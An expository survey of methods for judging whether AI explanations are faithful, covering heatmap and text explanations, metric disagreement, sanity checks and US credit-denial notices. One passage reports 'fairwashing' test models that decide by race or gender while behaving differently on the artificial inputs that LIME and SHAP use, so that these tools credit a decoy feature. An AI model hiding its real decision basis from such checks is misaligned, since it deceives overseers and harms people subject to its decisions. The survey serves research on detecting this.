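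The suggestion came without an explanation for 20 of the X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a textual explanation for 20, and with both for 20. Participants believed that these were four different AI systems, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, because an explanation can describe the X-ray largely accurately when the suggestion is wrong, or poorly when it is right.

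The participants clearly preferred text:

| Shown with the suggestion | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 39.6 |
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Text and heatmap | 2.05 | 43.1 |

Over all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. People were about 10% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when the text accompanying it was comparatively accurate than when they saw no explanation. Participants also believed the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text.

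Kayser and colleagues call the over-reliance on text severe. That description fits the results for wrong suggestions better than the overall results, in which participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% on average in the other conditions. Text made people more willing to agree, which also helped them when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor. The net effect therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If an explanation raises agreement by five percentage points for right and wrong suggestions alike, it raises accuracy by two points when 70% of suggestions are right ($0.7 \times 5 - 0.3 \times 5$) and lowers it by one point when 40% are right.

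Combining text and heatmap worked best when an accurate explanation accompanied a right suggestion or a poor explanation accompanied a wrong one. Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate with the combination than without any explanation, and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. A poor explanation can therefore be useful, because readers can tell from its errors that the suggestion may be wrong too. A judge that scores explanations for factual accuracy would mark it down, and would prefer the accurate text that led doctors to a wrong diagnosis.

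Designers can also show the reader a quality score next to the explanation. Hossain and colleagues found in *Believing without Seeing* that this can help people judge an answer when they cannot see the picture. But a misleading score can backfire. A user who saw a contrastiveness of 1.00 next to the wrong answer about the two solutions would have had one more reason to believe it.

### Whether the score belongs to the explanation or the reader

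The same explanations can get very different scores from different readers. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations improved the weaker language model's predictions by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two models to explain their own behavior and tested the explanations on five simulators of different strength. The trained models' explanations helped the weak simulators but hurt the strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims about the models that were often wrong.

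Part of the difference arises because readers who already predict the model's answers well have less room to improve. A reader who is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points. This limit explains smaller gains but not losses. Suppose the predictions that follow from an explanation are right 70% of the time, and every reader adopts them. A reader who would otherwise be right half the time gains 20 points, and one who would be right 90% of the time loses 20. For a given set of questions, the 70% depends only on the explanation and the model, but the gain or loss also depends on the reader.

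Even the 70% figure depends on readers drawing the same conclusions from the text. Chen and colleagues discuss the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks". A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to say that pigs can use chopsticks, but a model that does not class pigs as omnivores may answer "no" and still be consistent with its explanation. Chen and colleagues have readers rely on human knowledge in such cases. This is sensible if the explanation is for people, but it is a choice about how readers should interpret explanations.

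A language model may also be a poor substitute for a person. When Hase and colleagues took the simulator's role themselves for 600 cases, their case-by-case LAS values correlated only moderately with T5's, at 0.29. People were better at predicting people, and models at predicting models, by about 13 percentage points on average. Kayser and colleagues tested doctors who are not specialists, since they stand to gain most from such a system and would be likely to use it. An experienced radiologist might need the explanations less and spot more of their errors, so the figures on over-reliance may not apply to specialists.

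## Whether the metrics agree, and how metrics are tested

Two metrics that both measure faithfulness should usually rank the same explanations in the same order. Tests of written explanations often produce different rankings, as do metrics for heatmaps. Researchers have therefore measured how closely the metrics agree and looked for ways to test them.

### Consistency checks from psychology

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) uses three checks from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Psychologists check a test's consistency first, because a test that gives inconsistent results cannot be accurate. Consistency can be checked without knowing the correct answers, which is useful for heatmaps because nobody knows what the correct heatmap is.

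They used a network that classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with 86% accuracy. For all 10,000 test images, they made heatmaps with gradients, gradient × input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. They also included an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using the network at all. Three metrics scored the maps:

- *Most important first* is a version of deletion that stops after 100 of the 1,024 pixels and averages the drop in probability. Higher is better.
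- *Least important first* does the same in reverse order, so lower is better.
- *Single-pixel correlation* replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the drops with the attributions. Higher is better.

The replaced pixels got either the average color of the dataset or random colors.

The first check treats each image as a judge that ranks the explanation methods, and measures how far the judges agree. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

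$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The highest alpha was 0.48, so the rankings differed about half as much as random ones would. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. Without the edge detector, which the metrics ranked more consistently than the real methods, the highest value was 0.37.

When alpha is low, a method's average score is a poor guide to which heatmap to trust for the next picture. The metric may still be accurate, though. One explanation method may work better on frogs and another on ships, and an accurate metric would then rank the methods differently on the two kinds of image.

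The second check asks whether images that score high with one explanation method also score high with the others. The average correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.67, though a high value could simply mean that some images are easier to disrupt. The third check correlates the metrics with each other across images:

| Metrics compared | Sign if they agree | Gradients | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor |
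|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and most important first | + | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Single-pixel correlation and least important first | − | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| Most and least important first | − | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Most important first, with the two fills | + | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics do not measure the same thing. The third row supports this even more strongly than they suggest. A high score is better on one of the two metrics and a low score is better on the other, so the correlation would be negative if they agreed, but all four values are positive. This is probably because some predictions collapse no matter which pixels change, which raises both scores. Frog pictures fit this pattern, scoring better than other classes when the most important pixels were changed first and worse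 when the least important were changed first.

The edge detector's score shows that a metric can go badly wrong. It was one of the two best methods on the least-important-first metric, although it doesn't use the network at all. It marks large areas of even color as unimportant, and painting these in the average color removes little information.

These results come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present them only as proof that metrics can be unreliable. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Lörcher and Huber, 2024) applies two of the same checks to newer metrics, and *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes training the models differently to raise alpha. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) compares explanation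 methods on photographs of damaged barley grains and finds that no ranking of the methods holds for all metrics.

### Seventeen metrics on documents

A larger study, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), found more agreement. It scored 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics on models that process documents such as letters, forms and receipts. Of the four models, BERT and RoBERTa use only the text, LiLT also uses the page layout, and LayoutLMv3 uses the text, layout and image. On eight datasets, the models classified whole documents, labeled individual words (as a company name or date, for example) or answered questions. The explanation methods included gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP and attention rollout.

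Five faithfulness metrics ranked the methods very similarly: sufficiency, the average drop in the output when the most important parts are removed first, the area between the output curves for that removal order and its reverse, and two metrics that correlate attributions with drops in the output. Another metric, Sensitivity-N, correlated moderately with the rest, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Monotonicity Correlation correlated with just one other metric, and only weakly.

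Infidelity and Monotonicity correlated with none of the other metrics. Monotonicity is either 1 or 0, and a single small wobble in the curve makes it 0, so nearly every explanation got 0. Infidelity scores were almost identical for all methods except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues call both metrics unreliable, but they used a version of Infidelity that adds noise to the input, so their conclusion may not apply to versions that hide features.

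Some of the agreement comes from the metrics' shared setup. The metrics that hide parts of the input all used the same groups of words and image patches and the same fills, so they shared any errors these choices caused. Infidelity did not use the fills. The explanation methods used the same groups and fills, which may have helped occlusion, the overall winner, because it also works by hiding parts of the input.

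The results of Saifullah and colleagues do not contradict those of Tomsett and colleagues, who compared scores for individual images. Saifullah and colleagues compared rankings of whole methods, where errors on single inputs partly cancel out, as they do when text metrics score whole systems. Even perfect agreement would not show that the metrics are right, because they could all share a fault.

### Randomizing the model

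If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned parameters. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomized networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. The guided backpropagation maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

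For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. In a picture of a bird, the outline remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers were randomized, because the method multiplies gradients by the pixel values. The rank correlation of the absolute values reflected this similarity, but the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

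In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorize its training pictures but does no better than guessing on new ones. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels cannot explain how pictures relate to their labels.

Critics accept the basic idea but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise does extremely well. A common measure of the similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

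$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, two maps with a covariance of 0.5 get 0.50, while two unrelated noise maps get 0.005. Noise therefore appears to react strongly to the randomization, although it contains no information about either network. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain their good results.

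Their second objection is that randomizing only the top layers leaves much of the network's behavior in place. If the network is $g(\phi(x))$, with lower layers $\phi$ and top layers $g$, then a pixel that does not affect $\phi$ cannot affect the output, whatever happens to $g$. A faithful map should mark that pixel as unimportant both before and after randomization, so it should keep some of its structure. In one experiment, the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass stayed unimportant throughout.

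The test's result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld replaced the usual task with custom ones in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), and both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. They suspect that the test's requirement is too weak to distinguish between most existing methods. It still works as a minimum standard, since a map that never changes cannot explain what a network has learned, but changing more does not necessarily make a map better.

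Guided backpropagation failed the randomization test in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. Yet it scored better on faithfulness than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of pictures with blurred patches. Binder and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the randomization test. It could also come from the faithfulness metric, because blurring an edge destroys information for almost any network, and a map of edges might score well for that reason alone.

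Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested how metrics' scores react to small and large changes to a network and its input pictures. They multiplied the network's parameters by random factors. For the small change, the factors were close enough to 1 that the predicted class stayed the same, and for the large change, they varied enough to alter it. They also added weak and strong noise to the pictures. A good metric's scores should hardly move after a small change and should get worse after a large one. On ImageNet, the large parameter change worsened the scores of pixel-flipping, a metric related to deletion, in 86% of cases. It worsened Faithfulness Correlation scores in 55% of cases, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

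None of the ten metrics came close to the ideal overall score of 1. Pixel-flipping scored 0.70 and Faithfulness Correlation 0.48. Part of the gap comes from how the score is calculated. One of the score's four components is the average p-value of a statistical test that compares the scores before and after the small change. If the change moves scores up as often as down, this average will be about 0.5, as it was for most of the metrics, and the overall score can be at most 0.875.

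The large change raises a more serious doubt, because a method may explain a scrambled network as faithfully as a trained one, in which case an accurate score would stay the same.

### Sensible explanations against random ones

A simpler test is to give a metric a faithful explanation and a random one and see which scores better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* reports that Chan and colleagues compared metrics by how often they favor the faithful one, where half the time is no better than chance.

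Testing a metric requires knowing which explanation is faithful. If a metric ranks a standard method below chance, either the metric or the method could be at fault. Tomsett and colleagues found that SHAP and gradient × input did worse than random orders of pixels on a test that removes the least important pixels first. Both methods produce negative attributions, so the test began with the pixels that supposedly counted against the label. But the network's confidence in its answer was already above 99% for 59% of the images, so removing opposing evidence could hardly raise it further. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods beat the random orders. The poor result therefore seems to come at least partly from the metric.

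Beating random explanations is also a low standard, since most practical choices are between two reasonable heatmaps. The test of F-Fidelity was stricter because the metric had to rank heatmaps with increasing amounts of noise.

### Changing the metric's settings

A metric's result should not depend on arbitrary choices in how it is run. Tětková and colleagues list some of these choices for metrics that remove pixels, such as the fill color, whether the most or least important pixels are removed first, and how the resulting curve is turned into a score. If changing the fill color changes how explanations rank, the ranking partly reflects the fill color rather than the quality of the explanations.

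*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The data form four clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if $X_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so a correct explanation names $X_1$ rather than $X_2$. The paper tests a metric called PGI (prediction gap on important features), which adds random noise to the named feature and measures how much the output changes.

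At the point (2, 2), noise on $X_2$ never changes the output, so the wrong explanation always gets 0. Noise on $X_1$ changes the output only if it takes the value below zero. With normally distributed noise, the expected scores are:

| Standard deviation of the noise | PGI when the explanation names $X_1$ | PGI when it names $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0 |
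| 4 | 0.31 | 0 |

With little noise, PGI gives the two explanations nearly the same score. With a lot of noise, the scores differ clearly, but many of the altered points lie between or outside the clusters, where there are no real data. Rawal and colleagues argue that choosing the right amount of noise would require knowing the correct explanation in advance. That is true if the question is which feature the model uses. But very small changes to either feature make no difference at this point, so the near-zero scores in the first row are correct.

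### Data with known answers

In this example, the correct explanation is known because the researchers wrote the model. For trained networks, researchers can at least control the data. CLEVR-XAI, by Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek, pairs questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects with masks of the objects that matter for each answer. FunnyBirds uses computer-generated birds, which a program can redraw without a beak or a wing. Real images rarely allow such clear labels. The grain experts who worked with Tětková and colleagues sometimes judged that a whole grain looked unhealthy, and for grains with missing husk it was unclear whether to mark the bare area or its border.

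These labels show which parts of the picture determine the correct answer, but a network may base its answer on something else. Hedström and colleagues warn that only perfect knowledge of a model would give the true explanation. Suppose most large cubes in a collection of scenes are red. A network could learn to answer "red" whenever a question asks about the color of a large cube, without using the picture. A heatmap that marks the cube would match the label but misrepresent how the network reached its answer.

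Researchers can check this by changing the cube's color in the scene and running the network again. Because a program draws the whole picture, the change leaves no gray hole that could affect the answer. If the answer stays "red", the network did not use the color, and the label is wrong for this network. If researchers remove an object and the answer stays the same, however, redundant evidence may be the reason.

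More controlled tests usually require simpler models. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create heatmaps with known answers by using pictures drawn according to rules, but this worked only with very simple models. The results did not resemble those from more complex models, so a metric that passes on artificial data may still fail on photographs.

### Models with similar predictions

Several models can make nearly the same predictions, with nearly equal accuracy, while working differently inside. Such a group is called a *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, want explanations to reveal these differences, for instance when one model uses race and another doesn't. They rely on three principles for metrics that they had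 already proposed in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*:

- *Local contextualization*: the explanation that scores best should be able to vary from one input to another.
- *Model relativism*: it should also be able to vary from one model to another.
- *On-manifold evaluation*: the score should not depend on how the model treats artificial inputs unlike the real data.

The 2025 paper also introduced a metric, AXE, which measures how well the features named by an explanation predict the model's output. For each input, AXE takes the explanation's top $n$ features, finds the $k$ nearest cases in the dataset based on those features alone, and predicts the output from the model's outputs for these cases. The score is the share of correct predictions. In the two-feature example, the cases with a similar $X_1$ all have output 1, so naming $X_1$ gives the right prediction. Among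 the cases with a similar $X_2$, about half have output 1 and half have output 0, so naming $X_2$ gives a prediction no better than guessing.

One test of AXE used models designed to hide bias from explanation methods. Each model made its decisions on real data by race or gender alone, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generate, so those methods attributed the decisions to a harmless decoy feature. This is called *fairwashing*. Across ten such models for lending and criminal justice, AXE always scored the correct explanation above the decoys. PGI failed to do so in three cases and PGU, its counterpart for unimportant features, in seven. Even in one of the cases PGI passed, it gave explanations naming unrelated features 0.067 on average, compared with 0.006 for the correct explanation and 0 for the decoy.

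This is a strong result for AXE, but the test was favorable because a single feature determined every decision. Rawal and colleagues use a worked example, not an experiment, to show that some metrics can't tell apart models that work differently. One linear model weights its two features 0.7 and 0.3, and another weights them 0.5 and 0.3. Some metrics treat the weights as the correct explanation but compare only their signs or order, which are the same in both models, so they give any explanation the same score for both.

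AXE has a similar weakness. The only information it uses about a model is the model's predictions for the cases in the dataset, so if two models agree on all of these, any explanation gets the same AXE score for both, even if the models work differently. Suppose two columns of a table always contain the same values, and one model uses the first column while another uses the second. An explanation that names the wrong column then scores as well as one that names the right column. Only artificial inputs could reveal the difference, and the third principle rules them out. The second and third principles therefore conflict when the models in a Rashomon set are hardest to tell apart. AXE is also designed for tables, not pictures.

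### Picking the best-looking result

When metrics disagree, a company can report the one that ranks its product highest. If its explanation method and a competitor's are equally good, and five metrics each rank the two independently at random, at least one metric will rank the company's method higher 97% of the time. Real metrics are not independent, but each has settings that the company can also choose.

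Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, demonstrated this with a single metric, the area under the deletion curve. They compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), gradient maps and Kernel SHAP under 18 combinations of common settings. These varied the number of pixels removed per step, the fill (two kinds of noise or blurring) and whether to rescale the attributions. They then searched for the combination that most favored each method. On small chest X-rays, every method could come first (lower is better):

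| Settings | LRP | Gradients | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favor LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favor gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favor Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

All the settings are in common use, so a reader who sees only one row has no reason to suspect anything. Some of the leads are tiny, such as 19.55 against 19.95, and might disappear with other pictures. But changing a single setting can have a large effect. On handwritten digits, LRP went from last place to first when blurring replaced noise. On ImageNet, gradients stayed first in every search that Wickstrøm and colleagues report, even though they had the worst average rank over all settings. A company could therefore have found settings that put gradients behind other methods there too.

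The company can also choose among the explanations themselves. Rawal and colleagues show four explanations of one prediction that a patient has diabetes. The patient's body mass index is evidence for the prediction according to LIME and integrated gradients, but evidence against it according to SHAP. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* cites concerns that providers in legal settings can select explanations that are hard to contest.

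As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and reporting the average rank. This makes it harder to hide an unfavorable result, but it takes much more computation, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable. In their data, LRP and Kernel SHAP scored almost the same, at 0.29 and 0.31, and gradients scored worse, at 0.41 (lower is better). The ranks varied so much between settings that even this order is uncertain.

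## Choosing a metric by what the explanation claims

When two metrics rank the same explanations differently, one may be faulty, or they may be testing different things. In 2026, Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega argued in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that different metrics usually test different claims about the model. A developer or auditor therefore has to choose a metric based on what the explanation is for.

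### Accuracy needs a definite claim

They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, since a faithful explanation correctly represents the model's behavior. They add that one can judge accuracy only against a definite claim, and that heatmaps and rationales do not come with one. A rationale that marks the surfboard may mean that the answer depends on the surfboard, or that the surfboard is enough to produce the answer. Attributions are even more ambiguous, because a reader can take the numbers as predictions of how the score will change, as a ranking, or as a way to pick the top few features.

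Each metric is based on one of these readings, so two metrics can give conflicting scores without either being wrong, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness did for the picture of two dogs.

Shanklin and colleagues support this with a four-feature model, which is small enough that they can compute every score exactly. The model's score for the full input is 20. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the two features with the highest attributions.

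| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, exactly as the first attribution predicts. Of the three rationales, however, features 2 and 3 preserve the most of the score when shown without the others, and removing features 3 and 4 together lowers it the most. There is no sampling or noise here that could explain the disagreement.

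### A metric in three parts

To locate such differences, Shanklin and colleagues describe a metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. For an explanation $e$ of input $x$, with $s$ as the model's score for the output in question, they write

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

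The distribution $\nu$ determines the comparisons $\omega$, each of which yields an altered input $x'$. The rule $\ell$ turns the scores $s(x)$ and $s(x')$ into an assessment, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments, usually by averaging them. Higher values are better.

Sufficiency makes a single comparison, with an input $x'$ that shows only the rationale. The assessment is $s(x') - s(x)$, and there is nothing to combine. If "surfing" has a probability of 0.9 for the whole picture and 0.7 for the board alone, the result is −0.2. (The usual sufficiency score is the same number with the opposite sign.)

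Infidelity makes many comparisons, each with a random change $I$ to the input, so that $x' = x - I$. The assessment is

$$\ell = -\Big(s(x) - s(x') - \phi^{T}(x - x')\Big)^2$$

where $\phi$ is the attribution. If the attribution predicts a drop of 0.3 and the score falls by 0.1, that comparison contributes −0.04. The result is the mean over all changes. Written this way, sufficiency tests whether the marked region is enough, while infidelity tests whether the numbers predict what changes will do.

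Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics like this and sort them into three groups. The first group compares attributions with actual changes in the score. The second rewards explanations when disturbing the marked features has a large effect. The third rewards them when the marked features alone support the prediction, or when disturbing everything else makes no difference. Two metrics can also share part of their description. For example, comprehensiveness and a metric that removes image regions step by step both reward a fall in the score, and differ only in the inputs they compare.

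### Objections to the argument

People may disagree about what faithfulness is, rather than about how to make it precise. On one view, an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through the stated reason. Comparing inputs and outputs could then never establish faithfulness, as Parcalabescu and Frank argue for written explanations. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all the metrics they rewrote share one standard, the model's scores. This is nearly circular, because their framework admits only metrics that use those scores, which excludes ROAR, for example, because it retrains the model. Their account explains why tests of a fixed model's behavior give conflicting results, and they limit their conclusion to such tests. It cannot meet the objection that faithfulness requires evidence about the internal computation.

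The premise that accuracy requires a definite claim is also slightly too strong. The explanation that marked both dogs did at least as well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness as those that marked one dog or the lawn, so anyone choosing among the three could prefer it without deciding between the two readings. A definite claim is needed only when the readings favor different explanations.

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and completed it by considering what readers take an explanation to mean. They borrow two terms from social science. *Causal attribution* identifies the steps that led to a decision, and *social attribution* assigns an intention to them, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty." *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of the social science, stresses that social attribution concerns how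 people explain behavior, not its real causes. People also attribute intentions to software. Someone who sees highlighted words in a review may assume that the system summarized the review before judging it, or that it judged the whole review and then looked for supporting evidence.

In their terms, a faithful explanation is *aligned* if the system also behaves as the explanation's readers expect. They imagine a reviewer who finds a film on the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only by its length. One component of the system selects words from the review, and a second classifies the review from those words alone. The first has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it selects "disappointed", and the second answers "negative". The highlight correctly shows what the second component received. A reader will still draw the wrong conclusion, because replacing "Iran"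 with "Hawaii" would have changed the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg's solution is to predict from the whole text first, then select words, and finally verify that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. The highlight then means that these words are enough for the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that many highlights can pass this check, so specifying what a highlight claims does not leave only one valid explanation. They narrow the choice by asking why the model preferred its answer to one particular alternative.

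Readers' expectations are a poor guide when readers disagree. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) applies aligned faithfulness only to interpretations, on the grounds that evidence has no meaning until someone interprets it. This supports the premise that a heatmap alone does not determine what claim is being made, but it leaves open whose interpretation should count. Sometimes an outside authority decides. For example, the law can determine what a lender's explanation must convey, regardless of what the applicant would have assumed.

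Much of the disagreement between metrics may come from error, although metrics can also disagree without it. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), the paper that introduced ROAD, ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 by removing the most important pixels first, then ranked them again by removing the least important first. With retraining and a fixed fill color, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. Filling each gap with a slightly noisy average of the neighboring pixels raised the correlation to 0.61. Part of the problem was that the locations of the missing pixels revealed the class. For one method, a network that saw only which pixels were missing classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

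The fill therefore caused most of that disagreement. Some remained, and the paper suggests that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

In the three-part description, the fill is one of the choices about comparisons, so a new fill can look like a new claim. Shanklin and colleagues concede that such choices may be part of the claim or a matter of measurement. A useful test is whether anyone would defend the choice as part of what the explanation means. A bank might defend its choice of a particular approved customer as the point of comparison. Nobody offers a heatmap as a statement about gray gaps, so the gray fill is better treated as a matter of measurement.

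Shanklin and colleagues' analysis also leaves out textual explanations, though they expect that a similar analysis could cover other kinds of explanation. A sentence can leave its claim unclear too, as the one about the surfboard did, but textual explanations are tested differently. The three-part description applies to scoring one fixed explanation, whereas a tester who inserts a word into the input collects a new explanation for each edited version.

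### What a credit denial must explain

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the notices that US lenders send when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to the reasons. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, lenders must be specific and give the principal reasons, so it is not enough to tell applicants that they did not reach a qualifying score.

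*Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official interpretation, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the lender leave out no principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a reason, the notice must include it even when its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The rule thus puts faithfulness above plausibility. But the lender need not describe how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons, but describes more than four as unlikely to help.

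The comment also lets lenders choose how to select reasons, and gives two example methods. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either example.

In 2025, the CFPB withdrew some of its guidance on algorithms. This included *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which told lenders not to rely on sample reasons that did not match the real ones, and an earlier circular on complex algorithms that appears in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. In April 2026, the bureau also removed the "effects test", which concerned practices with discriminatory effects, from Regulation B. The change took effect on July 21, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer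 Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists no change to the required notices.

### How the Wells Fargo procedure picks reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for finding the reasons for a credit refusal. They worked at Wells Fargo, a US bank that later applied for a patent on the method. A model predicts the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses credit above some threshold. The procedure compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the lender would approve. It switches factors from the reference's values to the applicant's and uses Shapley values to divide the change in the model's output among the factors. Those with the largest Shapley values become the reasons. This version, with a single reference,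 is called *Baseline Shapley*.

The model's output here is the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated data for 50,000 customers, with a threshold of 25%. The reference applicant was at the 75th percentile on every predictor and had a default probability of 1.6%. The table shows how much of the difference in log-odds each group of factors accounts for.

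| Factors | Applicant with 29.4% default probability | Applicant with 85.8% default probability |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Utilization (use of available credit) | 0.5% | −0.3% |
| Past-due accounts | 0% | 75.7% |

Grouping related factors affects which reasons a notice gives. Without grouping, the two largest values for the second applicant are for two measures of late payment, at 31.3% and 28.9%, ahead of credit history at 26.5%. A notice with two reasons would then list late payment twice and omit credit history. Nair and colleagues group such factors because they are strongly correlated, and switching them separately can create applicants unlike any in the data.

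Shanklin and colleagues rewrite the procedure as a faithfulness metric. Let $N$ be a notice with $k$ reasons, $D$ a group of factors drawn at random with weights from the Shapley formula, and $x^{\setminus D}$ the application after the factors in $D$ take the reference's values. The score is

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right)$$

The metric is high if the log-odds fall most when $D$ contains many of the stated reasons. For a fixed number of reasons, it ranks notices in the same order as their average Shapley values. The procedure's own choice therefore always gets the best score, so the metric cannot test the procedure, but it can show which choices need a defense.

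### Which choices the setting supports

A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favor a reference close to the standard for approval. They also cite the official example that uses people who barely passed, and the law's educational purpose of helping applicants see where they fell short.

The reference in the demonstration is far from that standard. The log-odds are −0.88 for the applicant, whose default probability is 29.4%, −1.10 at the threshold, and −4.12 for the reference. Only about 7% of the difference that the notice explains lies between the applicant and the threshold, and the rest lies between an applicant who barely qualifies and an excellent one.

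The choice of reference applicant can change the main reason given for a decision. Suppose a short credit history adds 2.0 to an applicant's log-odds and recent inquiries add 1.0. Compared with an excellent applicant, who has 0 for both, credit history is the main reason. Compared with a barely approved applicant, who has 1.8 for history and 0.3 for inquiries, the differences are 0.2 and 0.7, so inquiries are the main reason.

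If the factors add up without interacting, averaging the procedure's results over everyone who just passed gives exactly the same result as the first official method. That is a good argument for using references near the threshold. But the second official method compares the applicant with all applicants, so the rules permit such references but don't require them. Nair and colleagues also allow them, and mention the nearest point at which the applicant would qualify. They caution that the boundary is an estimate and that using a different reference for every applicant may be hard to explain.

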